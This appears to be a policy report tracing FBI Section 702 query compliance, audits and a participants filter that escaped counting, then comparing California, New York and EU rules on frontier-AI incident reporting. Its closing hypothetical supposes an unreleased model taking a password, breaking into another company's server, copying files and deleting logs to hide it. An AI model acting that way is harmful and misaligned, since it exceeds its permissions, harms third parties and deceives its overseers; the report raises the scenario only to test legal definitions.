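According to the FISA Court's opinion, FBI staff ran about 3.1 million queries on a single system in 2017, while the other three agencies together used about 7,500 terms associated with Americans. The two figures are not comparable because the FBI's includes searches about foreigners, but the FBI could not produce a count for Americans alone.

Judge James Boasberg appointed three amici, Jonathan Cedarbaum, Amy Jeffress and John Cella, who objected to the FBI's plan. According to *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019), the government replied that FBI staff would have to research whether somebody was American before each search, which would take time away from investigations and discourage staff from searching at all. Otherwise, the government said, they would guess and fill the FBI's systems with unreliable information.

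Boasberg had some sympathy for these concerns but ruled on 18 October 2018 that the statute was clear. The Court of Review agreed in July 2019. Its judges pointed out that no one could use the FBI's log to give Congress or the court a list, or even a representative sample, of the Americans the FBI had searched for. They also thought the FBI was exaggerating the burden, because staff had to record whether a term belonged to an American only as far as was reasonably feasible, and could rely on standard presumptions when they did not know.

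### Thousands of people in one search

Boasberg also held that the way the FBI applied its search rules violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment, although he found the rules lawful as written. He was especially troubled by batch searches, in which an employee runs many terms at once with a single justification.

In March 2017, against the advice of the FBI's general counsel's office, an FBI unit searched for more than 70,000 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers associated with people who had access to FBI buildings and systems. emptywheel's *How Twelve Years of Warning and Six Years of Plodding Reform* lists further cases from the opinion. On 1 December 2017, FBI staff ran queries on 6,800 Social Security numbers, and within days the same part of the FBI ran another 1,600 queries, which it said it had not meant to run on raw data. Some time before 13 April 2018, another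 unit ran queries using 57,000 identifiers of people who worked at a particular place. Other searches were much smaller, such as 45 queries on people the FBI was vetting as possible sources.

An employee screening a large group may well have had a sensible purpose, since a spy with access to FBI computers could do great damage. But the standard required facts about each search term, and a reason that applied equally to 70,000 terms was not specific to any of them. Just Security's *The FISA Court's 702 Opinions, Part I* compares this with the theory behind bulk collection of phone records, which was that the government may examine everybody's data because some of it will be relevant. The reasoning is similar, though the FBI was searching data the government already held.

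The National Security Division attributed many of the violations to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard among FBI staff. Boasberg also found that the FBI and the division lacked a common understanding of the standard. This is a serious problem for self-reporting, because the auditors and the people they audited did not agree on what counted as a violation.

The government offered to have an FBI lawyer approve batch searches before anybody read the messages they returned. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2019) to the appeals court called this insufficient and argued that the Fourth Amendment required the FBI's searches of the data to be reasonable in themselves. Boasberg had already endorsed the amici's simpler suggestion that employees write down their reason for using a search term that identified an American before they read the results.

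The government appealed. The Court of Review decided only the dispute over the log. It left the constitutional question open because the FBI would have to rewrite its rules anyway, and it kept Boasberg's order on hold until the FISA Court ruled on the new version, which it did on 4 September 2019. For more than ten months, then, the FBI could continue a practice that a judge had found unconstitutional.

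### What the auditors found next

Under the new rules, the FBI's systems prompted employees to indicate whether each search term belonged to an American. If it did, the systems hid any Section 702 messages until the employee gave a reason. But the employee could pick the reason from a menu of common ones, which required little thought about the person.

The FBI's improper searches continued, and in November 2020 the court wrote that the problem appeared "more pervasive than was previously believed". In April 2022 Judge Rudolph Contreras reported a total of more than 278,000, mainly from 2020 and early 2021. The public learned of this in May 2023, when the government released his opinion.

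FBI staff searched for the messages of crime victims, people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and members of Congress. The Cato Institute noted that they also ran 467 queries on defense contractors without specific information that foreign adversaries were targeting those companies. Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) describes a batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran the search believed that the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department found sufficient grounds for only eight of the search terms.

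The figure of 278,000 is a count of search terms, not people, and each term in a batch counts separately. One analyst's decision to run the donor search accounts for about 7 percent of the total. FBI staff also did not necessarily read anyone's messages after a search. In at least one of the cases, Contreras noted that nobody had opened raw Section 702 information as a result.

The log that Congress had demanded was also unreliable. In 2021 the National Security Division found more than 60,000 searches with the wrong label. Over 90 percent of these were searches about Americans that FBI staff had labeled, often in large batches, as not about Americans. That label removed the extra protections for Americans.

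Since 2018 the FBI had needed a court order before reading the results of some searches for evidence of ordinary crimes. By September 2021 it had never asked for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations. When the government reported that in three months the FBI had run no searches about Americans solely for evidence of a crime, the court wrote that this "strains credulity". Walton had used the same phrase about the NSA in 2009.

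### How the audits worked

The National Security Division's lawyers reviewed only samples of the searches in these years, taken from some field offices and headquarters units. They worked from logs that the FBI gave them because they could not log in to its systems. They sent employees questionnaires, interviewed them and their supervisors, and decided which searches had met the standard. The division reported violations to the court and wrote up its findings for the head of the office.

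An auditor might ask about a search weeks or months after the employee ran it, and without a written reason, the employee might not remember why they had. The auditors also depended on a log that they later discovered left out some searches.

Sampling works especially poorly for batch searches. It can give a good estimate of a common error, such as a misspelled name, because the error will turn up in most samples. But a few employees ran batches of thousands of terms, and an auditor who visited a different office that year could miss them. The 278,000 searches include only the violations that somebody found, so the true number was probably higher. In 2023 the FISA Court cautioned that serious violations might have gone undetected because auditors could examine only a fraction of all queries.

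### New defaults and approvals

The most effective changes began in 2021, after Attorney General Merrick Garland told the FBI to resolve "any systemic compliance errors".

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June and August 2021 | The FBI's two main search systems exclude Section 702 data unless the employee chooses to include it |
| June 2021 | An FBI lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more queries |
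| Fall 2021 | Employees must explain searches about Americans in their own words before seeing the content |
| March 2022 | The FBI's deputy director must approve searches about politicians, political organizations and journalists |
| September 2023 | Employees must write the explanation before searching, and a lawyer must approve every batch |

The first change was simple and eliminated most of the accidental searches. Collyer had favored the same design for the NSA's search tools in April 2017, four years before the FBI adopted it.

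The 2023 change closed a loophole that had let some employees read the results of their searches about Americans without giving a reason. One employee labeled an American as a foreigner to get past the prompt.

The FBI's requirement that its lawyers approve every batch of searches made batches rare. The lawyers approved 51 from March to May 2022, but only one from September to November 2023. According to the inspector general's office, auditors had found tens of thousands of improper queries from batches between 2019 and 2021. After the requirement began, they found only two that failed the query standard.

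### Fewer searches and fewer errors

The FBI's searches about Americans fell sharply, according to ODNI's yearly statistical reports. The figures exclude repeated searches for the same term, and each year runs from December to November.

| Year ending in November | FBI queries about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |

The 2021 peak is misleading. About 1.9 million of that year's search terms came from a few large batches concerning foreign cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley. The Justice Department reviewed those batches and found them proper. ODNI originally put the year's total at about 3.4 million, counting repeats. Subtracting the cyberattack searches leaves about 1.5 million, not far above the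 1.3 million ODNI reported on the same basis for 2020.

The number of FBI searches for Americans' messages did fall after 2021, probably because of the new default rather than a loss of interest among agents. The FISA Court compared three months before the change with three months after it, found a "precipitous decline" and saw no other apparent explanation. Many of the earlier searches must therefore have come from people who had not chosen to search Section 702 data. By 2023 the number had fallen so far that the National Security Division and the FBI were encouraging staff to run searches that the rules allowed.

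The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, created in 2020, reported that 82 percent of the searches it checked from before the 2021 changes followed the rules, as did 96 percent of those from after the changes. The National Security Division found that 3.1 percent of the searches it reviewed in 2022 did not meet the query standard, down from 9.4 percent in 2021.

These figures don't form a single trend, because the auditors checked different searches and applied slightly different tests. Both auditors were also part of the Justice Department, as is the FBI, and the inspector general's office relied on the division's judgments instead of reassessing individual searches. Still, both would be unlikely to find such a clear improvement if there had been none. The rates are less informative about how serious the remaining violations were, since a misspelled name and a search for a campaign donor each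 count as one failure.

### Who deserves the credit

The inspector general's office credits oversight with exposing the problems and prompting the reforms. There is a good case for this. Justice Department lawyers found the improper searches and reported them, and the amici suggested a remedy that Boasberg adopted. In 2023 the court said it had seen no new violations "of comparable magnitude" to the earlier mass searches. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications* emphasizes that Boasberg approved most of the package before him.

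Just Security rejected this kind of account in 2019. It counted Boasberg's ruling as the fourth major opinion in ten years to document substantial violations under Section 702, and complained that the remedy was "just more record-keeping". That complaint undervalues records, because written reasons later helped auditors judge whether searches were justified. But under rules the court had accepted, the FBI reduced those reasons to choices from a menu, and most of the 278,000 improper searches came after the court accepted those rules.

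Critics made a similar complaint about Contreras's ruling after its release in 2023. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023) observes that Contreras described a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries" and then approved the FBI's revised procedures. The Cato Institute adds that no official was punished for the violations his opinion described. The FBI introduced penalties for careless searches in June 2023. By November 2024 it had decided more than 800 cases under them and found negligence in six, though many of the others involved typing errors and similar mistakes.

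Contreras had a better reason to approve than critics acknowledge, because the FBI had already changed its software and searches had fallen steeply. The renewal of November 2020 is harder to defend. The court knew that improper searches were widespread and that the 2019 rules had not stopped them, but it approved the renewal without first securing the change to the default search setting that the Justice Department's leaders ordered the following year. That change would have prevented many of the accidental searches, though not the analyst's deliberate search for 19,000 donors. The court could have known without another audit that employees would sometimes forget to untick a box.

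## Search tools left out of the FBI's counts, 2024 to 2026

When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, the FBI was reporting far fewer searches for Americans' messages than in 2021, and auditors were finding fewer errors. Congress wrote several of the FBI's new safeguards into the statute and added some of its own. Four months later, Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI staff could also pull up an American's messages with a filter. The FBI did not treat the filter as a search, so nobody had recorded its use.

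### What the 2024 law required

Under the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, an FBI employee who wants to search for an American's messages must first write down the facts that justify the search and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer. The Justice Department must then audit the search. FBI policy already required written reasons, but the Act added approval for every such search and replaced audits of a sample with audits of every one.

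The act also banned searches meant solely to find evidence of a crime, except for threats of death or serious injury and for litigation, such as handing evidence to a defendant. Political appointees may not take part in approving searches about politicians or journalists. Congress set the audit requirement to expire no later than 20 April 2026, but the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that the department keep auditing every search after that.

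These safeguards worked only if the FBI's software classed a search as a query. The system then prompted the employee for a reason and an approval and logged the query, and auditors worked from that log. If an employee found the messages in a way the software did not class as a query, the system neither prompted the employee nor logged the search, so auditors had no record of it to review.

### The participants filter

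The FBI's main system for surveillance data, whose name the government has blacked out, had an "advanced filter function". An employee chose a case file or a monitored account, from a menu or with a search bar, and the system listed the "participants", meaning everyone who had been in contact with the monitored account. Employees who used the menu also saw how often each participant appeared. They could pick a participant and read that person's messages.

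Suppose an agent opened the account of a foreign diplomat under surveillance and saw a list showing that a journalist in Chicago appeared 40 times. The agent would have needed a written reason and the approval of the FBI's deputy director to type the journalist's email address as a search, and an auditor would have checked the search later. But the agent could have selected the journalist from the list and read the messages with the diplomat without these checks.

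One can reasonably argue that this was not a query, because the agent was already allowed to look at the diplomat's messages and could have found the journalist's by scrolling. The filter only saved time, and perhaps spared other people's messages from being read. The FBI's internal auditors also recognize "post-query actions", which include sorting and some kinds of filtering. But the extra rules for Americans are meant to control whom the FBI singles out, and clicking on the journalist's name singles them out just as much as typing it.

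The National Security Division reached the same answer for a more technical reason. Its lawyers watched the filter in use, consulted FBI engineers, and concluded that the system ran a new search of the raw data each time, using the participant's account as the search term, rather than only sorting earlier results.

That settled the question for this tool, but a rule based on it could be evaded. Engineers could rebuild the filter to sort messages that the system had already loaded. The agent would see the same screen, and the FBI could argue that no query had taken place. Walton objected to something similar in 2009, when the NSA's protection of phone records depended on which database they were in.

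In an interview with The American Prospect (2026), Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center proposed that Congress define a query as any search meant to find or access information about an American, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". This would close the gap, but Congress would need to exempt harmless operations such as sorting results by date, for which agents might otherwise need a lawyer's approval.

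### How the lawyers found it

The National Security Division's lawyers cannot log in to the FBI's system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during office reviews and training sessions. They have periodically noticed functions that break the search rules. They learned about the participants filter in or around August 2024 and promptly told the court. The court described the filter in a footnote to its opinion of 17 September 2024 and ordered the government to report further.

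The division gave the court an interim update in December and its conclusion on 7 February 2025. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, so staff could keep using it for some months after the lawyers became concerned.

The system had not been set up to record each use of the filter, so the division could not count the uses or check the reasons for them. The division estimated that "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered searches would have passed the usual test for a query if the original search had, because the filter only narrowed the original results.

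That argument is weaker than it sounds. Although a diplomat's messages as a whole may well contain foreign intelligence, those with a landlord in Virginia probably do not. The division also found no sign that staff had used the filter to look for politicians, journalists or evidence of ordinary crimes. This is only slightly reassuring, since there were no records that would have shown such searches. Even a search with a good purpose probably broke the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping if it concerned an American.

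### What the court published in March 2025

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court dealt with the filter in less than a page of its opinion of 18 March 2025. The judge set out the National Security Division's conclusion and noted that the FBI had turned the filter off. The FBI had promised that if it ever turned the filter back on, it would notify the court and explain how it would follow the rules. The judge did not define "query". The court had asked its two amici in the case about the government's broad reading of a new provision on drug trafficking, not about search tools.

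The judge had much more information about the searches that the FBI had recorded:

| Searches reviewed | Number reviewed | Failed the query standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of 17 FBI field divisions, August 2023 to October 2024 | 19,364 | 171 (0.9 percent) |
| Audits of searches about Americans under the 2024 law, reported by 14 March 2025 | 4,732 | 31 (0.7 percent) |

These are good results, although in one division 46 of 396 searches failed. The labels were less reliable. For one quarter in 2024, the government reported 2,275 searches about Americans and 56 that staff had wrongly labeled as not about Americans. That kind of mistake matters most because the audits required by the 2024 law cover only searches the FBI has labeled as about Americans.

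The judge found other problems with automated tools. An FBI alert that marked surveillance records as empty may have run queries, and may have caused the FBI to keep some data too long. The FBI cannot tell how much, because it cannot distinguish the alert's marks from other marks. At the NSA, analysts could search Section 702 data with identifiers that the agency was monitoring under a presidential order, without confirming that each search met the Section 702 standard. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, but the government argued that the two definitions were equivalent in practice. The judge did not think the information provided fully supported that claim and demanded more information.

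The NSA also became slower to report possible violations. It is supposed to tell the Justice Department and ODNI within five business days if, for instance, a target turns out to be in the United States. After it moved to a new reporting system in August 2024, late notifications rose from 63 in one three-month period to 889 in the next. The government thought the new system had delayed notice of violations but had not caused more of them.

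The court approved the rules for another year, finding "on balance" that the agencies were likely to carry them out lawfully. For the filter, that finding was defensible because the FBI had switched it off. But the judge had no estimate of how often FBI staff had used the filter to look at Americans' messages, and could not have obtained one by asking.

ODNI (2025) released the opinion on 12 September 2025. ODNI's summary mentioned the court's remark that the FBI's compliance seemed to be improving, but it did not mention the filter.

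### The inspector general's report

In October 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general published a review, ordered by Congress, of the FBI's searches. The review found that the FBI had made all the changes to its searches that the 2024 law required, and that it no longer appeared to be running improper searches about Americans on the scale of a few years earlier. Most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors.

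Because the office relied on the National Security Division's audits, it could not see searches missing from the FBI's logs either. It warned that its review covered only one year and that the division might miss mislabeled searches. It also noted that a later court decision could change which FBI actions counted as violations, and one did within five months.

The office gives more detail about the filter than the court does. The office reports that the FBI rebuilt the filter during 2025 so that the system would record each use as a query and show the usual prompts. After the National Security Division judged that the new version followed the rules, the FBI turned it back on, and the division informed the court.

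The report also says that witnesses called the FBI's main search system "antiquated" and "brittle", and that the FBI cannot make some of the changes that would help staff follow the rules. The FBI's internal auditors, who were also checking every recorded search about an American, did not receive logs from a second search system until March 2025. Their office had more than a dozen vacancies, and its head resigned in April 2025 after the FBI announced that it would merge the office into another division.

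### What the counts leave out

The FBI's reported searches about Americans fell by another 90 percent in 2024 and then rose somewhat.

| Year ending in November | Reported FBI queries about Americans | Searches missing from the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 57,094 | Any made with the filter, if the FBI already had it |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Those made with the filter |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Those made with the filter before the FBI switched it off and, according to press reports, with similar tools |

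The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff report of 2 April 2026 describes a steep decline in these searches. Ten days later, the Brennan Center objected that the reported decline for 2024 rests on incomplete data and that the true number is "likely unknowable". It also warned against taking the better compliance rates at face value, since auditors never saw the searches made with the filter.

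The Brennan Center is right about the 2024 total, but some of the decline is probably real. Most of the fall since 2021 came before the 2024 law, and the change in the default search setting explains much of it. FBI staff would have had to use the filter on Americans about 50,000 more times in 2024 than in 2023 to cancel out the fall between those years.

The new law gave FBI staff a reason to switch from typed searches to the filter, so it is possible that some did. From April 2024, a typed search about an American required an approval form as well as a written reason, while the filter still required neither. FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general's office that paperwork and fear of discipline may have discouraged searches. In the published report, none of them suggested the filter as an explanation for the drop in counted searches, but nobody had formally analyzed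 the cause.

Once the FBI had rebuilt the filter, its uses should have appeared in the 2025 count, yet the reported total rose by only about 1,900. This suggests that staff had not been using the filter on Americans tens of thousands of times a year. The evidence is weak, because staff may have used the filter less once they had to give a reason, and other tools may have remained outside the count.

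Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) took the new total from an FBI letter to Congress. ODNI called the change a slight increase, which understates a rise of about a third, though the total remained low by past standards.

The American Prospect also pointed to a rise in searches for evidence that prosecutors must give to defendants, from 113 in 2024 to 1,083 in 2025. Goitein suspects that the FBI is misusing this exception. The number alone is not enough to tell whether she is right, but FBI staff recorded these searches, so an auditor can look up the criminal case behind each one, which no one can do for the old filter.

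### What the press reports about the March 2026 ruling

Everything about the filter so far comes from documents the government has published. The next ruling is still classified, and the public knows about it from leaks, unnamed sources and political talking points.

On 17 March 2026 the court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year. On 9 April The New York Times reported that the judge had also objected to tools that agencies use to process messages, and had ordered the agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" to comply with the rules for searches about Americans. The American Prospect explained that the Times had obtained unclassified talking points that the administration sent to Congress. This part of the account is fairly reliable, because the administration was asking Congress to renew the program and had no reason to invent a ruling against it.

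Other details come from people the newspapers did not name. One of them said that the FBI, the CIA and the NSA may not use filters to examine the messages of particular people who have been in contact with foreigners, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which relayed the Times's account. VPNLab.io (2026), summarizing a report by WIRED, wrote that the filters had let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records.

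Based on reports in the Times and The Washington Post, the Brennan Center believes that the FBI had been using "another, similar filtering tool", apparently with the Justice Department's approval. That may be correct, but the department had also approved the rebuilt participants filter in 2025, and outsiders cannot tell whether the judge objected to that filter, to a different tool or to both. If the judge rejected the rebuilt filter, the National Security Division examined a tool for months, certified its repair and still got the rule wrong. If the FBI had a second tool, the division either did not find it or did not think that using it counted as a query.

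The Justice Department is appealing, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling*, which also relied on the Times. No outcome was public by early December. It is unclear whether the agencies have to stop using the tools in the meantime. The FBI did not have to stop during the appeal of Boasberg's 2018 ruling.

### A lapsed law and a missed deadline

Congress debated renewing Section 702 that spring without a public version of the ruling. At the end of April, Senator Ron Wyden tried to attach a requirement for the ruling's quick release to a 45-day extension of the program. He settled for a letter from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee telling the administration they expected publication within 15 days, but the administration did not publish the ruling.

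The extension expired before Congress agreed on a longer one. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that a procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats. On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and Section 702 lapsed the next day. Collection continues under the court's March approval, which expires in March 2027, and companies still have to hand over data until then.

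The government must publish the court's significant opinions within 180 days, which for this one meant by 13 September. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that the date had passed without a release. ODNI had published the March 2025 opinion after 178 days, but the September 2024 opinion had also exceeded the limit, taking 227 days until its release on 2 May 2025 (ODNI, 2025).

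In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law. They asked the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General to explain the delay by 6 November and name the officials responsible. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) made the same accusation. On 24 November, 72 days after the deadline, EPIC sued ODNI for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act.

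A lawsuit can be a slow way to get such documents. The Cato Institute (2026), which had sued the FBI for records of Section 702 violations, complained in April that the FBI had finished reviewing them on 23 March, then held them for more than two weeks while Congress considered the renewal. The FBI withheld 14 pages entirely.

Supporters of the program want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director jointly asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would put lives at risk. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before January. He expects the new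 Congress, elected in November when his party did well, to pass "a very different 702".

More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defense bill to renew Section 702 and want the FBI to get a court order before it searches for Americans' messages, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. As of early December, the latest known vote on the program was the failed House vote of 11 June. If Congress renews Section 702 through the defense bill, most of the public debate over what counts as a query will have taken place without the court's most recent answer to that question.

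## AI rules that rely on developers' reports, 2023 to 2026

The FBI kept no record of how staff used its participants filter because it did not count clicking on a name as a query. The first laws on frontier AI similarly depend on definitions. In California, and from January 2027 in New York, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The developer is often the only one who can tell whether such an incident has happened, and the term excludes most accidents that hurt nobody.

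### From promises to laws

In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven leading AI companies to promise to test the safety and security of their systems before releasing them. No agency could enforce the promises. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the Commerce Department information about them, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, also arranged access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

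California then passed a binding law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The US government has kept to voluntary arrangements, most recently in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

### California: a short report within 15 days

SB 53 places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

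Other information goes confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

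An incident report under SB 53 need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. A compliance notice to the FISA Court must also explain what the government will change as a result. SB 53 does not require developers to explain what they will change or what caused the incident.

The quarterly summaries may also contain little if a company has done little assessment. A company's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, but the law does not set a standard for the assessment. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill does not prescribe "any particular standards" for developers' disclosures.

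In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach. They argue that AI companies have much of the technical expertise, and that legislators who write detailed rules too early may get stuck with bad ones. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws. They say the law also empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims.

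*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, disagrees about verification. It argues that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will have to start from press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports this argument. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the act does not let it inspect a company's systems or demand its logs. The Attorney General could obtain documents in a lawsuit but would first need a reason to sue. A FISA Court judge can at least order the government to answer questions at any time.

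In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. Outsiders can make such accusations because developers publish their frameworks. An unreleased model would be much harder to challenge this way, because OpenAI would not have had to publish anything about it.

The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. The NSA attorney who wrote the false description of the alert list in 2006 probably acted in good faith.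 Under a rule like this, the case would depend on whether it was reasonable to rely on colleagues who had not objected to the draft.

### New York: a shorter deadline and a power to add rules

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's SB 53, including its definitions, but sets a stricter reporting deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. Without the second condition, a company might delay its report by putting off a formal conclusion. SB 53 uses only the word "discovering", which leaves more room for argument. Both laws require large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but neither specifies how hard they must look, a weakness shared by the FISA Court's Rule 13.

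Reports in New York will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. The registration website opened on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

The office must agree to any change in the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries. It can also write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, for instance about what a company learns after an incident. That could be the most useful difference from California, because the office could ask about causes and repairs without waiting for the legislature. But the act, like SB 53, grants no power to inspect.

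### Europe: a regulator that can test models

The EU's AI Act does give the regulator that power. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models.

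A code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it to help show that they comply. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They also give the AI Office a safety report on each new model by the time it goes on the market.

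Under the act as adopted in 2024, the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to it, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving a misleading answer to a request for information. In surveillance, only the inspectors general have had comparable access. By early December 2026, though, the Commission had held these powers for only four months.

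| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | June 2026 |
| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | None |
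| Other duties to report | Framework; report at each release; summaries on internal use, normally quarterly | Same, plus registration | Notice of passing the computing threshold; documents on request; safety reports under the code | None; developers may offer access to models |
| Confidential recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | NSA and other agencies |
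| What the public sees | Frameworks and release reports, with redactions; anonymized yearly incident data from 2027 | Same, with yearly data from 2028 | Little; some summaries under the code | Nothing required |
| Power to inspect or demand records | None in the act | None in the act, but the office can add reporting duties | Yes | Only what developers offer |
| Maximum penalty for false or missing reports | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million | None |

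### The definitions

The two state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that regulators like such thresholds because a developer can measure computing power and knows roughly how much it will need before training starts. But a company can design a model to stay just under the threshold, and better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computing power. De Mooy adds that later training can make a model more capable without crossing the threshold. The state laws partly address this by counting the computing power used in later training, but an improvement that takes little computing power could still leave a model under the threshold.

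California's Department of Technology must review the threshold every year from 2027. It must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered. This requirement is sensible, and the surveillance rules would have benefited from a similar one, because nobody outside the NSA could have checked what the agency meant by "archived data".

The state laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Summaries often mention only deaths, which makes the threshold sound higher than it is. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading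 the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Legislature's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, in the same terms as California's law:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
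- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered harm. This duty is much narrower than the intelligence agencies'. The NSA must tell the FISA Court if an analyst searches phone records with an unapproved number, even if nobody reads the results. A developer whose most dangerous model is stolen does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe.

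Neither law defines "internal use". Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation, and only deployment triggers a public report. The framework must cover decisions to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the laws don't define "extensively" either. The gap matters because developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) observes.

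### An unauthorized action that injures nobody

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model to write software. One night the model finds a password it was not supposed to have, breaks into another company's server and copies some files. An engineer notices the next morning. Nobody is hurt, and the cleanup costs $2 million.

California's law does not require an incident report on these facts. The developer's weights are safe, nobody is injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion. If the model also deleted its activity logs to hide the break-in, the fourth category might apply. The developer would have to decide whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". An engineer might think it obviously did, while a company lawyer might call it an isolated failure that staff caught within hours. The state would probably not learn about the disagreement, because the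 company files a report only if it decides the incident qualifies.

The answers would be the same under New York's law, though the company would have to report a qualifying deception to the state sooner. In both states, the company might include the break-in in its next internal-use summary if it treated the event as part of its assessment of catastrophic risk. If the company had promised in its framework to report such events, failing to do so would be a violation.

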